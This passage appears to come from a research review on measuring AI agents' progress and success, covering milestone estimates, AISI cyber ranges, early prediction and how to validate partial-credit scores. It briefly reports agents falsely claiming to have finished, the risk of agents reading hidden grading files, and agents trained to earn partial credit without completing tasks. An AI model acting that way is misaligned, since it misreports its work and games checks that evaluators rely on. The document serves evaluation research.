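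Højmark and colleagues graded the full attempts in two ways. The strict grading required the correct answer to every milestone in the right order, as the method assumes. The other was based only on the final answer. The table shows five of the ten tasks and the average over all ten.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full attempts, strict grading | Full attempts, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
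| Modify and run a script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Trail of text files | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Volume of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Under strict grading, the estimates were close to the measured rates. When only the final answer counted, they were too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the measured rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. Two of those seven missed by less than two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in the full attempts, but the method clearly tended to underestimate.

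The method counts only one route to the solution, so it misses successes that agents achieve by other routes. Of the 1,000 full attempts, 582 ended with the correct answer, and 121 of those hadn't given every milestone answer correctly and in order. Højmark and colleagues expect this error to be larger on more complex work. For example, an agent repairing a large program can often start with any of several bugs.

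In a dangerous-capability test, an error in this direction is worse because it makes an agent look safer than it is. An evaluator could reduce it by choosing tasks whose steps have only one sensible order. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, comes close because an agent has to download the software before creating a wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address.

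The choice of starting point can matter as much as the order. On the script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and the attempts at the second milestone started from their poor solutions. When those attempts started from a human-written solution instead, the estimated success rate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rates were 1% and 3%, so the first estimate was too low and the second too high.

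Phuong and colleagues also had a method for estimating success on milestones that an agent never passes. At each step, a human expert reads through several possible next actions, from most to least probable according to the model, and picks the first that seems helpful. If the expert picks number $i$, the method multiplies its estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even picking the top choice halves the estimate, and ten such steps reduce it to less than one in 1,000. The agent succeeded 96% of the time on a task where it had to keep doubling a number, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. The method underestimated success on all ten tasks.

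### When an agent can try again

A milestone estimate describes a single attempt, but an agent in use may make many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of eventual success depends heavily on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a task has four milestones, each try at a milestone has a 10% chance of success, and the agent has 40 tries. Its chance of finishing is about 0.3% if every failure sends it back to the start, and 58% if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

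The same applies to a record with no successes. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of the four milestones. Under their model, if each failure erases all progress, we can conclude from this record with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing in 169 tries. If the agent keeps its progress, the same conclusion holds for only ten tries. An agent that saves its work to disk is probably closer to the second case.

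Both figures rest on the assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in the run, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in use than from the evaluator's prepared state. Milestone tests don't check this. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent finds a workable plan in one run out of ten and then passes both, but passes neither in the other nine runs. Fresh runs from each prepared state succeed 10% of the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the true success rate is 10%. Starting the second milestone from runs in which the agent passed the first, with its plan included, would avoid this error.

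### Steps completed in cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses partial scores in its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. For each model, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens the model has processed, up to 100 million per run.

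AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete runs on this range. Before then, every model had a success rate of zero, so only the step counts distinguished them. The table compares three models with the forecast for 32 equally hard steps. The figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, come from a joint British and American test in July, which The Decoder covered.

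| Model | Average steps completed | Forecast success rate with equal steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 of 32 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The step counts rank the models correctly, but the forecasts are all too high. Together they imply about nine complete runs, but only four runs were completed. Ten runs per model is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that some later steps are harder than the early ones. The token limit may also have ended some runs early, since Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit.

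AISI reported the first complete runs two months after Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. An average of 16 steps might also have led readers to expect a much longer wait. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

The newer version also did better on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version of Mythos Preview never did. AISI had warned that the April result didn't necessarily show weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in sections with ordinary office technology. Because an early obstacle caused the low step count, the count was little help in predicting how the model would do on later steps.

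Fast early progress is no better a forecast. In tests that AISI published in July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such progress curves don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The distinction affects the forecast because a missing skill might stop every run at the same place, while poor planning would leave some chance of getting through.

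By December, The Last Ones was of little use for comparing the strongest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with its twelfth stopped by an infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, which makes it harder to write a fixed list of steps in advance.

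### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Gradual improvement can look like a sudden new ability when an agent goes from never finishing a task to finishing it in every run. If a task has 32 steps and the agent's failure rate on each step falls from 10% to 2%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 52%. At a failure rate of 0.5% per step, the success rate is 85%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that many of these results came from all-or-nothing scores. For example, a multi-digit arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. When they scored such answers by the number of wrong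 symbols, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, they also found that small models sometimes got the whole answer right, although these models had scored zero on smaller tests.

Jason Wei, who helped lead the earlier work on emergent abilities, replied that people usually need the exact answer. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a jump in exact answers matters even if the underlying improvement is gradual. Du and colleagues (2024) gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they had learned to predict text in training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the models reached a certain level of text prediction, then began to rise. This also happened with continuous scores, so some jumps don't depend on an all-or-nothing metric.

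For agents, a smooth progress curve can't settle the matter, because the progress score may barely change when an agent gains a real ability at a late bottleneck. Suppose the agent in the ten-step example learns the one step it lacked, and its chance of passing that step rises from 0.01 to 0.8. Its success rate rises from 0.13% to 11%, but its average progress rises by only 0.01. If the missing skill is at the start of the task, the progress score can jump as sharply as the success rate.

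A graded measure can make past improvement look smoother and still forecast the next model poorly, even though Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives reason to hope that it would let evaluators anticipate a jump. AISI's graded measure for shorter cyber tasks estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. They also completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the measure could no longer show how far ahead they were.

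### Forecasting from an unfinished run

Evaluators can also try to predict whether a run in progress will succeed. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 has useful data on this, because its program grades the agent's work every 30 minutes during a three-hour run.

In Li and colleagues' analysis of these checkpoints, the average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of 693 runs, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and 60 reached the pass mark of 0.95 only after that point. After an hour, 181 runs still gained more than 0.05, and 38 passed. Of the 65 runs that ended below an earlier score, 55 were still falling later in the run.

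Agents with the same early score can also finish with different scores. On the 47 tasks that don't involve reconstruction, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.53 after an hour. Two hours later, GPT-6 Astra had reached 0.56 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.58.

Differences in speed have a larger effect. Hunyuan hy4, a model from Tencent, takes 141 seconds per step, about six times as long as the fastest model. It ranks fourth by tasks solved in three hours, but a one-hour limit would put it ninth. It needs fewer steps to solve a task than GPT-5.6 Sol does (a median of 58 versus 68), so comparing the two after an hour would mostly measure how quickly each model responds.

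An agent's own statement that it has finished is a poor predictor of success. Across all models, 92% of such claims came in runs that never passed. Li and colleagues also examined the commands that agents typed. In successful runs, agents edited files more and repeated themselves less, but among 800 runs that failed at the three-hour limit, these habits didn't reliably indicate which runs had made more progress.

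Anyone who tests a forecast on old records also has to avoid using information from the future. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a checkpoint halfway through each run. Nobody knows where halfway is until the run has ended, and the run's length may be related to whether it succeeded. The paper therefore uses checkpoints at fixed numbers of turns. Even then, short runs end before the later checkpoints, so a forecast may seem to improve with time only because the mix of runs has changed. Comparing the same runs at every checkpoint removes this effect.

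### Predicting the final reward

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict which unfinished coding runs will succeed in *Before the Rollout Ends*. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), compares several runs on the same task after a fixed number of turns. A model writes a weighted list of criteria for that task and stage, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug or tested its edit, using lessons retrieved from earlier tasks where CER's judge ranked runs wrongly. The judge scores each unfinished run against the list, and the agent continues from the most promising ones.

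CER was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table shows how often the run chosen from eight candidates solved the problem.

| How the run is chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| By CER, 20 turns at a time | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| By CER, 60 turns at a time | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| With knowledge of the final results | 76.2% | 78.6% |

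With 60 turns, CER closed about half of the gap between random choice and perfect choice, so early behaviour helps predict the outcome on these tasks. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because agents often correct small mistakes but rarely give up an early wrong idea about the cause of a bug.

The scores are still weak predictors of which of two runs will succeed. When the team used CER to train a smaller model, it had 21,938 pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. The successful run had the higher CER score in 60.9% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Some mismatches between score and outcome may come from the judge's errors, and some from events after the cutoff that no judge could have foreseen.

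Training on these early scores nevertheless worked about as well as training on final results. The model solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% for the usual method, and training used about half as many tokens. The two-point lead is less certain than the saving in tokens. The reported margins of error cover only the variation between test runs, so the lead might disappear if the models were retrained.

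CER only has to rank runs on the same task and doesn't estimate a probability of success, so a score of 0.7 can mean a likely success on one problem and a likely failure on another. Yao and colleagues also point out that the accuracy of an early score is hard to measure directly, because each unfinished run usually continues only once. If a run with a 30% chance of success fails, that single result can't show whether 30% was the right forecast. Continuing from the same point many times would answer the question, but it would use the computation that early prediction is supposed to save.

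The method also depends on tasks that agents solve fairly often, because it learns by comparing successful and failed runs on the same problem. This comparison is impossible on problems where no run has succeeded, and a dangerous-capability test may consist entirely of such problems.

Early prediction could hide the successes that evaluators are looking for. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a predictor that stops a run once its prediction is confident enough and records that prediction in place of the real result. On a task that an agent completes once in 1,000 attempts, a predictor that always stops the run and records a failure would be right 99.9% of the time, but the agent's measured success rate would be zero.

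## How can one test whether a progress score tracks completion?

A benchmark builder can test a progress score on ordinary runs before publishing it. The test requires a few simple baseline programs, a record of the scores during each run, and some hours of human checking.

This section uses a made-up example in which two agents, X and Y, each attempt five office tasks ten times, for 100 runs in total. Every task has five equally weighted subgoals, and a run succeeds if it meets all five. In the sales report task, the agent must find the figures, put them in a table, add correct totals, write the report and send it to the director.

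| Task | Average final score, X | Average final score, Y | Completed by X | Completed by Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | 0.90 | 0.94 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Expense claim | 0.82 | 0.82 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Trip plan | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Contract summary | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Stock audit | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All tasks | 0.72 | 0.68 | 12 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

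X has the higher progress score, but Y completes half as many tasks again.

### Find the floor and the ceiling

The builder starts with three agents that can't do the work. One does nothing, one takes valid actions at random, and one is a script that opens the files named in the task and creates an empty document with the requested name. Suppose the first two average 0.00 and 0.04, and the script scores 0.20 on four of the tasks and 0.60 on the stock audit, where two more subgoals only require sheets with the right names. X's 0.80 on the stock audit is then one subgoal above the script's score, though the script does no auditing, and Y's 0.52 is below it.

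A reference solution tests the top of the scale. It should score 1.0 every time, and so should a second solution that completes the task in a different way. For the second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues also had a language model check that the instructions contain enough information to satisfy the grader.

If the reference solution fails, the task may be impossible. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial websites for training web agents and found a workable path to the goal for only 48.6% of the original tasks. One task was to order a wireless mouse for under $30, but no button on the site could change the order's status to "placed". An agent could earn credit for finding the right mouse but could not complete the task. After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% of the tasks had a workable path.

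A broken task of this kind would produce high scores and no successes, like the stock audit in the example. But the reference solution completes the audit, so the failures come from the agents.

### Remove the agreement that comes from the definition

In many benchmarks, success means a progress score of 1. Khanal and colleagues use this definition for their weighted subtasks, and *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, counts an attempt as a full pass only if its reward is exactly 1. Every completed run then outscores every failed run by definition. This is called part-whole correlation, in which two measures are correlated because one contains the other.

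A high rank correlation between final score and success is weak evidence that partial credit tracks completion. In the example, the correlation is 0.82, and it stays at 0.82 if the builder shuffles the final scores of the 70 failed runs, which makes their partial credit random.

Dropping the last subgoal from the score helps only a little, because success also requires the other four. In the example, 54 runs met the first four subgoals, and 30 of those finished. The other 46 runs failed by definition, whatever partial credit they had. The comparison is still useful because it shows the builder how often each agent finished after meeting the first four subgoals. X did so in 12 of 31 runs, and Y in 18 of 23.

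A better test is to score each run at a fixed step and see whether it later succeeds. A run with a score of 0.4 can still succeed or fail. The builder should leave out runs that have already finished, since their score of 1 matches success by definition. This can remove a lot of data. In Li and colleagues' three-hour runs, 58% of the successes came within the first hour.

Suppose the office runs last up to 40 steps and the builder scores them after step 20, when none has finished. Each cell shows how many of the runs with that score later succeeded.

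| Task | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | – | 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 20 |
| Expense claim | – | 2 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 10 of 20 |
| Trip plan | 0 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 6 | – | 4 of 20 |
| Contract summary | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 4 | – | 2 of 20 |
| Stock audit | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 20 |
| All tasks | 0 of 18 | 8 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 10 of 18 | 30 of 100 |

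### Measure what is left

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The 30 successes and 70 failures form 2,100 pairs. The successful run had the higher midway score in 1,268 of them and the two runs tied in 512, so the AUROC is $(1268+256)/2100$, or 0.73. The AUROC for final scores is 1.00 by definition.

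Spearman's rank correlation between midway score and success is 0.37, but the highest possible value for these scores is 0.73, because an outcome with only two values produces many ties. For a yes-or-no outcome, Spearman's correlation contains the same information as AUROC. It is more useful for comparing rankings of many agents, as in the correlation of 0.74 on the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, or for comparing scores with graded human ratings.

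Calibration error measures whether the scores can serve as probabilities. The builder groups runs with similar scores and computes

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar P_b-S_b\big|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ runs, $\bar P_b$ is its average score and $S_b$ is its success rate. At 0.6 in the example, 37.5% of runs succeeded, an error of 22.5 points. The average over all groups is 0.20, and every group's score is too high. The builder could replace each score by the observed success rate, but the new numbers would hold only for similar agents and tasks. A low calibration error is also not enough. A score that gave every run 0.30 would have an error of zero here and couldn't tell any two runs apart.

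The high-progress failure rate is the share of runs above a chosen score that fail. Eight of the 18 runs with a midway score of 0.8 failed, or 44%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 66%.

The final high-progress failure rate depends on whether the cutoff includes 0.8. With five equal subgoals, a final score above 0.8 can only be 1.0, so the rate is zero by definition. If scores of exactly 0.8 also count, the rate is 24 of 54 (44%) overall, with 61% for X and 22% for Y.

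A scoring rule can also lower this rate even if the agents behave the same. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, the grader caps the score, for example at 0.60, if a run fails an essential requirement, so such runs never count as high-progress failures. The cap makes the score less misleading, but a low failure rate above 0.8 is then little evidence of how well lower scores track completion.

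None of these measures works well when successes are very rare. Four of the models tested on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, with average partial scores of 32.2% to 40.0%. At those rates, a hundred runs would contain about one to four successes. The builder could test the score with stronger agents or on easier versions of the tasks, but would have to assume that the result carries over to the original agents and tasks.

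### Compare runs of the same task

The AUROC of 0.73 includes many pairs of runs from different tasks. If a sales report scores higher than a contract summary and succeeds while the summary fails, that pair raises the AUROC even if the score only reflects which task is easier. Only 284 of the 2,100 pairs compare runs of the same task, and among these the AUROC is 0.64. On the sales report alone it is 0.52, barely better than guessing.

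Calibration also varies between tasks. Runs with a midway score of 0.8 succeeded on six of eight sales reports and none of the four stock audits. Pooling the tasks gives a success rate of 56%, which is too low for the sales reports and too high for the stock audits.

Choosing the best of several attempts at one task requires knowing how well the score tracks completion within tasks. Differences between tasks can also help when predicting how many runs will succeed across a mix of tasks.

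### A calibration claim that conflicts with its definitions

Zhang and colleagues used all four measures to compare three training rewards. The first, a surface reward, gave credit for visible changes such as clicks and edited forms. The second used an LLM judge to estimate how much of the task was complete from what the web pages showed. The third checked the website's database and other records for conditions such as the right product being in the cart. The runs came from partly trained agents on websites that weren't used for training.

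The database-grounded reward agreed best with success. The surface reward was too high for agents that clicked and typed a lot, and the LLM judge gave high scores when a page looked right but the database was wrong. Both errors support checking database records rather than the agent's activity or the page's appearance.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the database-grounded score was well calibrated, so that a final score of 0.7 meant roughly a 70% chance of success. This conflicts with their definitions, in which each condition is necessary for completing the task and the progress score is a weighted average of the conditions met. A run that ends at 0.7 has missed at least one necessary condition, so it has failed. The success rate should be zero at every final score below 1, as in the office example.

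Some of the conditions may not need to hold at the end of a successful run. One condition for the wireless mouse task is that the right product is in the cart. Many shops empty the cart when a customer places an order, so a completed order could fail that condition and score 0.8 on five equally weighted conditions. The calibration curve may instead have used scores from earlier in the runs, although the paper describes them as final. Counting the successful runs that ended below 1 would test whether every condition is necessary, since there should be none if so.

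The comparison between the rewards also favors the progress reward, because Zhang and colleagues derive its conditions from the same completion rule that decides success, and a program checks both against the same records. If the rule omits the delivery address, a run that sends a mouse to the wrong house gets full progress and counts as a success. The surface reward and the LLM judge don't share the rule, so they agree less with the result even where their partial credit is just as informative. A fairer comparison would score runs partway through, or have people who haven't seen the conditions decide which runs succeeded.

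### Change the weights, the pass mark and the tasks

X leads Y by 0.72 to 0.68 when all subgoals count equally. If delivery counts for half and the other four share the rest, Y leads by 0.56 to 0.54. The order changes when delivery has about 43% of the weight. Changing the pass mark can also change the order. X passes 31 runs and Y passes 23 with a mark of 0.8, but X passes 12 and Y passes 18 with a mark of 1.0.

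The builder can check how much the ranking depends on the choice of tasks by drawing five tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recomputing the averages with each task's runs kept together. Over all possible draws, X has the higher progress score in 71%, Y in 26%, and they tie in the rest. X's lead comes entirely from the stock audit, the task with the highest floor. Y's lead in completed tasks is more robust, since Y is ahead in 99% of draws and they tie in the rest.

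*Bank-World* uses this method for its error margins. One Gemini model had an average reward of 0.513 over 200 attempts, with a 95% interval from 0.363 to 0.662. That margin is about 0.15 either way, and it would have been at most about 0.07 if the 200 attempts had been independent. But they cover only 25 tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks don't show how the model would do on others.

### Optimise against the score

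A score that predicts success in ordinary runs may stop predicting it once someone tries to raise the score. The builder can do a mild test of this without new runs. For each office task, the builder picks one of the runs with the highest midway score. This selection raises the average midway score from 0.50 to 0.72 and the average success rate from 30% to 40%. Selecting by score therefore helps, but success rises much less than the score.

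The builder should also train an agent on the score, if only briefly, and compare its success rate before and after, because training can produce new behaviour, whereas selection can only find behaviour already in the data. Suppose training raises the average final score from 0.70 to 0.82 while the success rate stays at 30%. The average score of failed runs has then risen from 0.57 to 0.74, so the agent has learned to earn more partial credit without completing the task more often.

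Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from a test like this. Agents trained with progress rewards completed 58.7% of tasks on new artificial websites, compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded only for success. They also did better on outside benchmarks with their own success checks: 43.8% against 37.2% on WebShop, and 55.4% against 48.5% on MiniWoB++, a set of short browser tasks. On part of WebArena they scored 18.6% against 14.7%, but the margins of error overlap. The agents given progress rewards also earned 1 for finishing a task, and at most 0.5 for all their progress, so none trained on progress alone.

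*SkillGen* (Ding, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used subgoal progress to choose which example actions to put in a model's prompt. The table compares SkillGen with the rival method that had the next-highest progress. The last column uses the formula for failed runs from the earlier WebShop example.

| Model and tasks | Method | Progress | Success | Progress of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, household tasks | Best rival | 52.9% | 17.8% | about 43% |
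| GPT-4o-mini, household tasks | SkillGen | 55.1% | 29.8% | about 36% |
| Qwen-Turbo, grid world | Best rival | 55.8% | 45.5% | about 19% |
| Qwen-Turbo, grid world | SkillGen | 59.4% | 45.5% | about 26% |

With SkillGen, success on the household tasks rose by 12 points and progress by only two. In the grid world, the whole gain came from partial credit. Judged by progress alone, SkillGen would have seemed to help more in the grid world.

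Builders can also use published experiments that report both progress and success before and after a change. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of making agents stop when they were stuck, with four models in five of AgentBoard's environments. The progress rate fell in 42 of the 60 comparisons with the unmodified agents, and success fell in 38 of those 42 and rose in none. The progress rate rose in the other 18, but success rose in only six of those. A fall in the progress rate was therefore a much more reliable sign of a fall in success than a rise was of a rise. Each environment had between 20 and 134 tasks, so many of these changes amount to one or two tasks and could be due to chance.

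### Check the labels and the grader

Final checkers also make mistakes, so the builder needs people to relabel some of the runs. These reviewers should not have written the subgoals, and they should not see the automatic score or the agent's name. The sample should include both successes and failures, with extra high-progress failures, because a wrong verdict does the most damage there. Suppose the reviewers find that X produced a correct audit in two of its ten stock audit runs, but in a file format that the checker rejected. X then has 14 successes to Y's 18, and the stock audit is no longer a task that no agent completes.

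The reviewers also have to look at runs in the middle of the scale. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark set in Minecraft, compared its automatic milestones with human ratings from 1 to 5, but only for runs that met every milestone or none. Runs that met every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that met none averaged below 3. The paper presents this as evidence that the milestones reliably stand in for human judgement, but the comparison doesn't test whether partial credit matches human ratings for the runs in between.

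Zhang and colleagues checked their repaired websites with a second program, written separately from the one that guided the repairs, and manually replayed a sample of tasks. The second program found a workable path for 92.9% of tasks, and 91.7% of the replayed tasks worked, close to the original 94.8%. These results are good evidence that the tasks can be completed, but they don't test whether the progress conditions are the right ones.

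The grader also needs protection from the agent. Li and colleagues grade the work during the run, so a careless setup could expose hidden test data to the agent. They separated the grader from the agent's processes, deleted the grader's logs before the agent resumed, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had opened grading files. They replaced the affected results with clean reruns. An agent that reads the hidden tests can raise both its progress score and its success rate, so comparing the two would not reveal the leak.

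### Comparing reward functions directly

When a progress score is also a training reward, researchers can compare it with the task's true reward without training an agent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance for this called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC treats two rewards as the same if they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential-based shaping, neither of which changes the best policy.

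EPIC first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form. For a move from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, this is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. Any shaping reward in $R$ raises some of these terms and lowers others by the same amount, so it cancels. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

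Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on two samples of moves, and the true return of agents trained on it. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, expert's moves only | Distance, expert and random moves | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
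| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Among the learned rewards, a smaller distance went with a better return. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, "Mirage", to fool such distance measures. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The expert never goes there, so its moves don't reveal the problem. Testing a progress score only on good runs can miss the same kind of problem, which is another reason to include random and surface-only agents.

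EPIC's guarantee also depends on how the loss is measured. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between the true reward and another reward limits how much true reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the other one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) showed in *STARC* that this limit does not hold when the loss is measured relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. They proposed a family of distances that take the environment's rules into account and do provide such a limit. In small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost reward was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates from samples can still be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, for example, two equivalent rewards had an estimated STARC distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, although the rewards were ranked correctly.

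A more basic problem with using EPIC to evaluate partial credit is that it removes the part of a progress score that separates one failed run from another. If a reward consists only of changes in a potential, EPIC's standard form of it is zero everywhere. A trainer can use EPIC to check whether a reward changes the task, but not whether a run scored 0.6 got further than one scored 0.4. EPIC also requires the true reward, which evaluators outside simple simulations rarely have.

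### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use human preferences instead of a true reward. A person compares pairs of runs, and the trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the order of their returns agrees with the person's choices:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement.

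In the paper's example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked by reward. A person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67.

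The same calculation works for progress scores. Suppose the sales director compares four runs. The agent delivered a report in the first (1.0), finished a report but never sent it in the second (0.8), delivered only a table of figures in the third (0.4), and only found the figures in the fourth (0.2). The director ranks the delivered report first, then the table, and considers the other two equally useless. Four pairs agree, one is reversed, and one is tied in the director's ranking but not in the scores, which gives $3/\sqrt{5\times 6}$, or 0.55. Three of the four agreeing pairs include the completed run, so a builder should also compute the coefficient for failed runs alone. Here it is 0, though there are only three failed runs.

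Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the runs in each pair start under the same conditions and continue indefinitely. If the runs end, the leftover shaping term can change their order.

Muslimani and colleagues asked eleven people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a small grid. The participants chose the better one 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" preferences came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows that the coefficient is useful when the preferences are right, but not how well it works with the inconsistent preferences of real people. In the same environment, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200, so a builder may need only a small, varied set of runs.

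*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used human judgements and a harder problem. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by one author's choices between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when not. The groups had six and five people and results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study is still a useful test of whether better alignment leads to completion, because it measured successful landings rather than reward.

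### What to report beside a progress score

- The list of subgoals with their weights, and whether success requires all of them.
- The scores of do-nothing, random and surface-only agents and of a reference solution, for each task.
- The success rate and the average score of failed runs, for each agent.
- AUROC and calibration error for unfinished runs at a fixed step, within tasks and overall, with the number of successes.
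- The high-progress failure rate for each agent, with the exact cutoff and the number of runs above it.
- Error margins from resampling whole tasks, and any rankings that change with the weights or the pass mark.
- Agreement between the grader and independent people, separately for each agent and for failed runs.
- The change in success after someone has optimised an agent against the score.
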